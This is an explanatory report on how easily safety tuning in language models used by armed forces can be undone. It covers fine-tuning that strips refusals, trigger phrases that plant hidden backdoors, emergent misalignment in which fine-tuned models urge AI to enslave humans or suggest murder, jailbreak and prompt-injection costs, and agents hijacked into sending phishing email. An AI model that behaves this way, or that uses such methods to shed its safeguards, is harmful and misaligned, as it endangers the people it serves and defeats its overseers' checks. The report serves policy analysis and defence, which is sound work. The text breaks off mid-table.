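# How Durable Is Safety Tuning in AI Models Used for National Security?

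## What safety tuning is and how armed forces run language models

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt; ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all run on language models. Safety tuning is the late stage of training in which the developer teaches the model to refuse some requests and to be cautious about others. Developers do this tuning mostly with the general public in mind, since a member of the public may ask for help with a fraud or a bomb. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use the same models, but their needs and the threats they face are different. A soldier may have a lawful reason to ask about explosives, and a hostile state that obtains a military model has the staff and money to try to train the refusals out of it.

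Large-scale military use of language models is new. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary at the US Department of Defense, as saying that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By September 2026, some 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for unclassified work, and about half a million of them seemed to use it nearly every day. Mazol added that the department would also put the most capable commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks. Some classified systems already depend on commercial models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by early September the department had completed about 90 percent of a switch from the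 developer Anthropic to its competitors, after a dispute over contract terms.

### From pretraining to refusal

A language model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights make up the trained model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy of the files can run the model and alter it.

Training sets a model's weights in stages. During pretraining, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network predicts the text badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The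 resulting base model has absorbed a wide range of information, including some that could help a person do harm, but it does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

In post-training, the developer trains the base model further, on far fewer examples than in pretraining, until it answers questions the way the developer wants. Some of these examples are sample answers that people have written, and others are sets of answers that people have compared. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that deals with requests the model should decline or treat with care.

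Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) shows how two versions of one model responded to a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. The early version wrote the email, in which a stranded traveller claimed to have lost a wallet and phone to robbers. The later version, which had been safety-tuned, refused, described scam emails as unethical and potentially illegal, and offered help with something else. The pair is an illustration and not a controlled comparison, because the early version had already learned to follow instructions and the later one had gone through general training as well as safety training.

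In a controlled experiment described in the paper, Meta's researchers held the ordinary training examples fixed at about 900,000 and raised the number of safety examples in steps from none to about 100,000. Safety scores rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. However, the model also refused more innocent requests. Even with all the safety examples, it wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts. It refused a much larger share of 210 prompts that the researchers had chosen because they look dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

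Llama 2 is old by the standards of the field, but its tuning method is still in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers still tune their models mainly with human feedback, and almost all leading models now also go through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model with hostile prompts and trains it to withstand them.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request on grounds of safety or policy. Declining for lack of ability, as when a chatbot without a camera declines to join a video call, does not count. The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of test requests that a model refuses, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the set contains. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the user may legitimately make, so it depends on who is asking. A question about the blast radius of a mortar shell might warrant a refusal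 from a public chatbot but an answer on an artillery officer's terminal.

Safety tuning also produces caution, a model's tendency to warn, hedge or choose the less drastic option when it does not refuse. A test that counts only refusals does not measure caution. For example, a model that answers every question in a war game but keeps recommending talks over air strikes is cautious, yet its refusal rate is zero.

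Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports, and an army might use its field manuals. Developers use the same technique for safety tuning, for example to train a model to refuse to write scam emails. Anyone else who can fine-tune the model can use different examples to train it to write them again.

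### Three layers of protection and three levels of access

A commercial model has three layers of protection. The innermost is its trained behaviour. The next is system-level safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and account controls that an operator runs around the model, outside its weights. The outermost is the contract, which forbids certain uses and lets the developer withdraw the service from a customer who breaks its terms.

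OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes a case with all three. The company supplies models that have kept their safety training. It also runs and updates its own classifiers, which are programs that sort text or behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. The contract prohibits, among other things, the deliberate surveillance of people in the United States. OpenAI says other laboratories had reduced their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a competitor's account, but such an arrangement is possible, and it would leave the contract as nearly the only safeguard.

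How many of the layers an adversary has to defeat depends on what the adversary can reach.

| What the adversary has | Behaviour trained into the weights | System-level safeguards | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Stands, though prompts may get around it | Stand | Stand; the developer can close the account |
| A fine-tuning service run by the developer | Open to change through the training examples | Stand, and can cover the training examples too | Stand; the developer can close the account |
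| A copy of the weights | Stands until the holder trains it away | Fall | Survive only as a legal claim |

An adversary who has only prompt access, perhaps through a false or stolen account, can send requests and read replies. Contract terms alone will not deter a foreign intelligence service, but they give the developer grounds to cut off the adversary's access.

A fine-tuning service lets a customer upload examples, on which the developer trains a private copy of the model. The customer can use that copy but never handles its weights. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued that such services bring the risks of a closed model close to those of an open one. The developer can still inspect the uploads and filter the replies, because the model runs on the developer's machines. But inspection can miss harmful uploads, because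 the brief's experiments on two models from 2023 showed that examples with nothing overtly harmful in them could also break down refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still lists both hostile and benign fine-tuning among the changes that bring out harmful behaviour in models that are relatively safe as released.

People can get a copy of a model's weights legally if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download them, or they can steal one, with much the same technical result. Casper and colleagues describe what the developer then loses. Whoever holds the weights can easily disable any filter supplied with the model, nobody can monitor use centrally, and the developer cannot recall a faulty model. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company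 went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Of the three layers, only the trained behaviour is copied with the weights, and the holder is free to fine-tune it.

### Where the weights sit

The custodian of a model is the body that holds the weights and runs the servers, which may be the developer, a cloud contractor or the government. In May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Such agreements can involve quite different technical arrangements, and four are common.

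In a developer-run classified cloud, the government sends prompts over a secure network and the developer keeps control of the model. OpenAI said that under its February 2026 agreement, it deploys its models only through the cloud, assigns engineers with security clearances to the work, and does not put its models on devices in the field. A cloud contractor can run the hardware. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported in July that the two companies would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence work. Unless the contract grants more, the military customer in such a cloud can send prompts but cannot access the weights, like an ordinary subscriber.

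When a government runs a model on its own servers, it has a large say in which filters run and who reads the logs. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its supercomputer Venado, which had moved to a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3, a model whose weights OpenAI has not published.

Some units need a model on a device in the field because a ship or a patrol may lose its connection. *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a pilot programme in the Pacific that is taking advanced AI tools to such units. The hardware is also getting smaller. *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) describes a machine about the size of a laptop, which its maker showed at a trade event for special operations forces. A device that runs a model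 without a network has to carry the weights, so an enemy who captures the device may capture them too. Encryption can make that harder, but a filter on a distant server cannot help because the model runs without a connection to it.

In the remaining arrangement, the government downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it in-house for its own purposes. A 2026 presidential memorandum directs national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions, according to the White House. 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news item, reports that the US Army's AI integration centre and the start-up EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned a military model on 1.4 million conversations that users had held with an earlier chatbot, CamoGPT. The partners say that errors on key military tasks fell by as much as 37 percent, and the model runs on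 machines with no outside connection. An adversary can also download the original open-weight model, so only the adapted version is secret.

The custodian also decides who can change a model after delivery. The same memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company or other body can disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on without prior approval. On a government server, agencies can do this mostly by restricting access. In a developer's cloud, the requirement also applies to the filters, which the developer expects to keep updating.

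### Durability as a budget

A safeguard's durability is the minimum combination of examples, computing, money and skill an attacker needs to remove it. The model must also remain useful, or the attacker gains nothing. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and retains its general capability.

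Because durability is the least an attacker needs to remove a safeguard, researchers learn more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If they remove a safeguard for 100 dollars, its durability in money is at most 100 dollars. If they spend 100 dollars and fail, another method might have worked, or the same method with more training. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the option to keep training favours the attacker. The developer sets the safeguard once, before release, while the holder of the weights sees the result before choosing how long to train. Surviving one training run of fixed length therefore does not show that a safeguard is durable.

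Developers have responded with tamper-resistant safeguards, which are built into a model's weights and intended to survive later fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so these methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. If they are right, it is useful to ask how much removing a safeguard costs and who can afford it, since an expense that stops a hobbyist may be negligible for a ministry of defence.

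A model's owner or customer, as well as an enemy, may want its refusals removed. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* after a lawsuit over public records. From the customer's side, this can be a reasonable request to eliminate over-refusal. Low durability makes it easier for a military to adapt its own model, but it becomes a danger once somebody else has a copy, since removing the safety tuning may take about the same effort for both.

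Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Stanford HAI reported that fine-tuning on popular, benign datasets weakened the refusals of both models it tested, though by less than deliberate attacks did. An army that fine-tunes a model on its own conversations to improve accuracy runs the same risk. The relevant measure here is how far an ordinary fine-tuning job shifts refusals and caution, since there is no attacker whose budget could be measured.

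## How much fine-tuning it takes to undo safety tuning

Researchers measure how durable a model's safety tuning is by giving the model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The results depend heavily on the training examples. Some teams train on harmful examples, as an enemy with stolen weights would. Others train on harmless text, or on specialist material such as cyber-security data, to test whether a customer who only wants to improve the model would also weaken its safety tuning.

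### Training on harmful examples

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which cost less than 20 cents. Before and after the training, they gave the model 330 requests for uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4, a more capable model, grade each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent. Training on a hundred examples raised it only slightly further, to 91.8 percent. The smallest Llama 2 chat model, with 7 billion weights, was slightly more resistant. Ten examples raised its share of harmful answers from 0.3 percent to 50 percent, and fifty raised it to 80 percent. Meta's own experiments on Llama 2 had used up to 100,000 safety examples.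 Because so few harmful examples could undo safety tuning on that scale, Qi and colleagues suggested that it changes a model only superficially.

The other paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), dealt with an attacker who has the weights. The researchers fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, on one graphics processor (GPU). They spent less than 200 dollars on renting the GPU and producing the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95 percent, while the altered one refused five. The team searched the replies for stock phrases of refusal and also had a person read every one, so the low count is not an artefact of the search. The altered model scored about one point higher than the original on two standard tests of general ability, so the fine-tuning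 caused no measurable loss of ability.

By July 2024, the price of removing safety tuning had fallen to less than $2.50 for a newer Llama model of the same size, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). The process took 45 minutes on one GPU.

Those models are now out of date, but later ones did no better. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a progress report published by the research group FAR.AI in February 2025, covers four of them. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the most capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro). They used 3,000 examples for the open-weight model and 5,000 for each of the others, and combined the training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals. Before training, all four models refused almost all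 harmful requests, and none scored above 6 percent on a scale of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Afterwards, all four scored above 80 percent and refused very little.

One version of the group's DeepSeek model refused only 1.7 percent of requests and scored over 93 percent for harm, higher than the version the team chose to report. When the researchers read its replies, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers had become much worse. An automatic grader had given it a high harm score because it sounded compliant. A refusal rate near zero therefore does not show that an attacker has a useful model. Lermen and colleagues' tests of general ability are a partial check, but they consist of multiple-choice questions and do not measure whether instructions for something dangerous would work, which an intelligence service seeking help with a weapon would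 need to know.

Screening customers' uploads did little to protect the closed models in 2023. OpenAI's screening stopped none of the hundred harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted, although GPT-4 identified all of them as harmful when the team used it as a grader. The team also wrote ten examples with no overtly harmful content, which passed every screen they tried, including GPT-4. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on these ten examples raised its share of harmful answers from zero to 87.3 percent.

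By 2025, the results differed between companies. Google's fine-tuning service accepted Murphy and colleagues' harmful data unaltered. OpenAI's accepted the data when it was disguised, and Anthropic's appeared to block that disguise but accepted another. The researchers thought that even a simple filter on the models' replies would have stopped their attack, and were surprised that the companies had not used one. All three companies have since replaced these models several times, so the experiment is evidence only about screening in early 2025.

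### Accidental loss from harmless examples

Qi and colleagues also measured accidental loss of safety tuning by fine-tuning the same two models on popular public datasets of everyday instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent with one dataset and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent with another. Llama 2's rate rose from under 1 percent to 16.1 percent with the first and 12.1 percent with the second. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than other kinds, so an average over all categories could hide a large loss in one that matters to a particular user. Mixing 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the first dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to around 20 percent, still well above the original 5.5 percent.

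More recent experiments confirm the effect, but their estimates of its size differ. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports more harmful answers from two models with 7 billion weights after training on school mathematics, judging the sentiment of sentences, and code. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion weights) refused only 60.5 to 65.5 percent of harmful requests on three test sets after ordinary fine-tuning on a broad set of harmless instructions. Fine-tuning on medical questions and answers had a similar effect. A protective training method proposed in the same paper kept refusals at about 95 percent, so the loss is avoidable.

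*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an earlier estimate, at the low end of the range, that harmless fine-tuning raises harmful responses by only 6.51 percent in models of the conventional design. These studies use different models, data and tests, and nobody has a formula for predicting how much safety a planned fine-tuning job would remove, so the customer has to measure it.

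Hospitals, like defence agencies, want specialist models and have reason to fear unsafe ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with their general-purpose counterparts in the role of controlling a care robot. Medical training brought no significant overall gain in safety. Three families of medical model (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than the models they came from, while a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer. The paper's explanation is that developers tune medical models to score well on clinical questions, which rewards answering and may make the models less likely to refuse. The loss of safety in the three families was unintended, and UltraMedical's improvement suggests that a developer who pays attention can avoid it.

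### Specialist data like a defence ministry's

Defence organisations are already doing this kind of tuning. One example is the US Army's project with EdgeRunner AI. Another is *SALUTE* (2026), which built a model for military question answering from doctrine and a decade of defence news. It continued the model's pretraining on defence text, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers, and finally trained it on preferences between replies. Each stage changes weights that the model's refusals also depend on.

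The closest large experiment on refusals and related safeguards, from the University of Kent, uses cyber-security material. ElZemity, Arief and Li (*CyberLLMInstruct*, 2025) assembled 54,928 instructions with answers, about a third of them on malware and a quarter on phishing and other deception. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models on this data, each in under two days on a single GPU. Then they attacked the models with automatically generated hostile prompts and scored their resistance from 0 to 1.

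After training, every model scored lower in every category of attack. The largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B's resistance to prompt injection (input written to make a model act against its instructions), which fell from 0.95 to 0.15. Over the same training, the model's accuracy on a 10,000-question cyber-security quiz rose from 71 to 89 percent, so an organisation that looked only at the quiz would have considered the training a success.

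The Kent team repeated the work in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), using a different set of attacks and four models, three of them from the first study. The team ran 14,395 tests on each version and counted how often it produced something harmful or inappropriate. Mistral 7B failed 9.1 percent of the prompt-injection tests before training and 68.7 percent after it. Across all models and categories, the tuned versions failed between 48.5 and 77.5 percent of the time. Some of the tests don't measure refusal; one, for example, checks whether a model invents software packages that do not exist. So the figures are best read as showing a broad loss of reliability under attack.

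How far this result applies to a ministry depends on its data. The Kent collection deliberately includes descriptions of how to carry out attacks, so it resembles both the harmful examples in the earlier experiments and a specialist's reference library. The team did not train separate models on the benign and malicious parts, and acknowledges in the first paper that it cannot say how much each contributed. A cyber command's training material might be very similar. A logistics corps that tunes a model on supply manuals is closer to the harmless case, where the losses are usually smaller.

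The second Kent paper also tests a remedy. The team rewrote every entry in the collection, keeping the technical content but adding a warning about misuse, a note on the law and an explanation of the defensive purpose. Models trained on the rewritten collection resisted most attacks better than the untouched models did. Mistral 7B, for example, failed only 6.3 percent of the prompt-injection tests. However, all four models failed slightly more of the misinformation tests than their untouched versions did.

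This result is encouraging for anyone who has to train on sensitive material, since the method requires only editing the data. However, the paper gives no quiz scores for the models trained on rewritten data to support its claim that they kept their technical usefulness. It also does not measure over-refusal, and a model trained on answers full of warnings may well give unnecessary warnings to professionals. The researchers wanted a language model to do the rewriting, but many commercial models refused to handle the material, so they used a DeepSeek model that they could run themselves. A military customer with a similar archive should expect the same problem.

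The table sets the budgets side by side. The third column gives the least access that each experiment needed.

| Date | Model | Access needed | Budget | Before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning service | 10 harmful examples; under 20 cents | Harmful answers 1.8% → 88.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning service | One public collection of harmless instructions | Harmful answers 5.5% → 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
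| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Weights | One GPU; under 200 dollars | Refusals 95% → 0.6% | Lermen and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Weights | One GPU for 45 minutes; under 2.50 dollars | Safety tuning removed | *Badllama 3* |
| February 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Fine-tuning service | 5,000 examples each | Refusals almost 100% → very few | Murphy and colleagues |
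| February 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | Weights | 3,000 examples, half of them harmless | Refusals almost 100% → very few | Murphy and colleagues |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Weights | 54,928 cyber examples; one GPU for under two days | Resistance to prompt injection 0.95 → 0.15 | ElZemity and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Mistral 7B | Weights | The same 54,928 examples | Failures under prompt injection 9.1% → 68.7% | ElZemity and colleagues |
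| May 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Weights | One public collection of harmless instructions | Refusals down to 60.5–65.5% | *RefusalGuard* |

The measures in the fifth column are not interchangeable. A model that gives harmful answers to 88.8 percent of requests does not necessarily refuse the other 11.2 percent, because it may answer some of them vaguely or wrongly. In every row that lists a price, a private individual could easily afford it, and so could a state.

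### Emergent misalignment

These experiments all concern models doing something harmful when a user asks for it. Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it to. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior changes how it behaves on unrelated subjects.

A team led by Jan Betley described the effect in February 2025 and published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature* the following January. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave disturbing replies to innocent questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity,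 and it advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider having him killed. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they were harmful or hostile in ways its developer never intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave them about 50 percent of the time.

Betley and colleagues narrowed down the cause by training comparison models. One was trained on the same tasks with secure answers, and another on the same insecure code but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The team hypothesizes that the model picks up on the intent implied by the examples, so it learns malice from code that slips a flaw into someone's program without telling them, but not from code that includes a flaw on request. If that is right, it would help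 for a cyber unit training a model to write exploits to state the purpose in the training data. The Kent team's rewritten collection did something similar for a different reason.

The most likely military use of fine-tuning is to cut excessive refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein warn, using a hypothetical example, that a defence ministry which does this could end up with a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Evidence from Betley and colleagues suggests otherwise. They tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, and those models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment. A ministry that only trains away refusals therefore risks misuse but has less reason to expect a hostile model, unless its training examples also teach deceit or bad advice.

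Later work has found that the effect is real but inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. They also point out that Betley's team had picked the eight questions because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6 percent.

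Insecure code may be a weak trigger for misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from Llama 3.3 70B rose from zero to 40.7 percent after training on risky financial advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding test questions on the subject of the training. On average across the models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, while several other datasets had a marked effect.

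The models differed just as widely. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, a small French model that also lost some general ability in training. Model size did not predict the amount of change. The two newest models changed least, which might mean that developers have improved something. Domingues and colleagues are cautious about that explanation because their training method altered only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture and may have had little effect on it. The other new model, Gemma 4 31B, barely changed on most measures but became considerably more deceptive.

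Some apparent findings have also turned out to result from quirks in the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after training on only a few good examples. This was largely because the replies in the two sets of training data differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. A ministry should therefore not assume that brief corrective training has permanently fixed a model.

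Researchers disagree about whether stopping fine-tuning early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would, because they found that a model with 32 billion weights kept improving at the task after misalignment began to appear. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of their models at regular intervals and found that the models gained most of the skill before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90 percent of the skill. The two findings are compatible if the customer will accept a slightly less skilled model.

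Stopping early requires access to the model's intermediate versions, which a government has when it trains on its own servers. Schreiber and Goldstein could not get these versions of GPT-4o from OpenAI's service, so they had the service make smaller adjustments at each training step. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

Refusal tests are a poor way to detect any of this. Betley's insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, average refusal rates changed by about six points at most, and in some models they rose. Llama 3.3 70B shifted by 0.306 on the scale of bad behaviour while its refusals fell by only four points, a drop that acceptance testers could easily miss or attribute to chance.

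Damage to safety tuning is even harder to detect when someone hides it deliberately. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had similarly altered GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a secret phrase weakened its refusals. The altered model gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of test requests without the phrase, close to the original model's 1.8 percent, and to 63.3 percent of requests with it. A ministry that receives a fine-tuned model from a contractor, or downloads one that a stranger has adapted, would see only the lower rate unless it knew the phrase.

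## What prompts alone can do

When a model refuses to answer, many users cannot fine-tune it and can only reword their prompts. These users include foreign agents with stolen accounts and soldiers in a hurry with honest questions. Researchers have measured how often such rewording succeeds and how much effort it takes.

### Changing only the stated reason

In July 2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism published results from the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the team had identified. Every prompt was a single written question. The testers used no jailbreaks, asked no follow-up questions and did not try again after a refusal.

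The team gave its requests an openly harmful purpose, no stated purpose, or an innocent purpose such as research. When it changed the purpose from harm to research and kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent.

Overall, the models fully refused 57 percent of requests. For another 15 percent, they warned that the request was dangerous but then supplied the content. An automatic grader that checks only for a warning would count those replies as refusals.

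The team compared the answers with equivalent web searches run by an AI agent to judge whether they were useful. About a third of the responses gave more help with making a weapon or planning an attack than the searches did. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public sources at least once, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

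Refusal rates varied widely by subject. The models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (keeping a plot hidden), planning by AI agents, and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism attributes this to developers guarding against the questions they expected. Another possible reason is that questions about secrecy and planning resemble requests for ordinary security advice or staff work, so a model trained to refuse them would turn away many legitimate users.

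Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, both open-weight, and posted them publicly. These two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If the overall average includes them and every model answered the same number of prompts, the other 25 fully refused about 61 percent of requests. Among those 25, closed models were not consistently safer than open ones. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind.

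The average also combines large flagship models with some of only 7 billion weights, so it is a poor guide to any one model a ministry might buy. The effect of the stated purpose is more informative, because the technical request was the same each time.

### What a single question misses

Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as lower bounds, since real users can persist after a refusal. For some models, a test made up of single, direct questions would miss how easily the safeguards fail. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Its safeguards failed 98 to 100 percent of the time under three simple attacks, which took between 15 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest attack was a prompt that somebody had published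 for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack.

American government testers had found a similar weakness in earlier DeepSeek models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three of them with four American models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

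CAISI also tested attacks by an adversary who has no account and can only plant text where a model will read it. A model working as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser, may come across instructions that an attacker has left in a document. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. An intelligence analyst's agent would be exposed to this attack whenever it read captured or foreign material.

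Resistance to planted instructions has improved since then, at least in the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of such attacks, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. An agent that reads thousands of hostile documents might still fail occasionally.

Single-question tests can also make a hosted model's safeguards look weaker than they are. An operator who sees a whole conversation, or months of an account's activity, can notice a pattern that no single message reveals. OpenAI may respond to such a pattern by applying stricter filters or closing the account. But single-question tests also miss a tactic included in OpenAI's threat model, in which users spread a harmful project over several sessions and accounts so that each step looks permissible.

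### The rising cost of defeating hosted models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how durable safeguards are against prompts by how many hours its experts must work to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a wide range of malicious requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts defeated the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. For the second system, they needed more than seven hours and a new attack.

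Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI found much less progress on others. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available attacks, and the same model could be much easier to defeat on other subjects than on biology. More capable models were not noticeably more robust, so the institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. The experts eventually found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

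Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The research group FAR.AI, which also published the DeepSeek-V4-Pro tests, measures the cost in money instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four leading hosted models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal attack.

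Researchers spent 58 dollars to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, meaning an attack that worked in every area they tested. An attack that worked only for cyberattacks took 24 dollars. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than 300 dollars. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method would cost more than 14,000 dollars. They assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and they held back some attacks. For some models, an expert's involvement raised the number of successful attacks about tenfold. An intelligence service could easily afford even 14,000 dollars, but spending it wouldn't guarantee success, and the developer might detect the search.

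These results show that hosting a model does not by itself make its safeguards hard to defeat. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are hosted models, and Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. The operator also has to build effective defences around the model or train them into it.

### How much of the gain is outside the weights

It matters to a defence customer whether the developer has trained the model to refuse or added safeguards outside it, because only trained refusals are copied with the weights. AISI attributes the recent progress to a mixture of new kinds of safety training, real-time monitoring, and faster work to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The monitoring and the jailbreak fixes are mostly the operator's work.

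OpenAI's figures can be used to partly separate the effects of a model's training from those of the safeguards around it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company made GPT-5.6 more robust mainly by improving the safeguards around the model, including classifiers that read its internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into training the model itself. The system card gives refusal rates for three successive models on a fixed set of hostile prompts, with the production filters switched off.

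| Subject of the hostile prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
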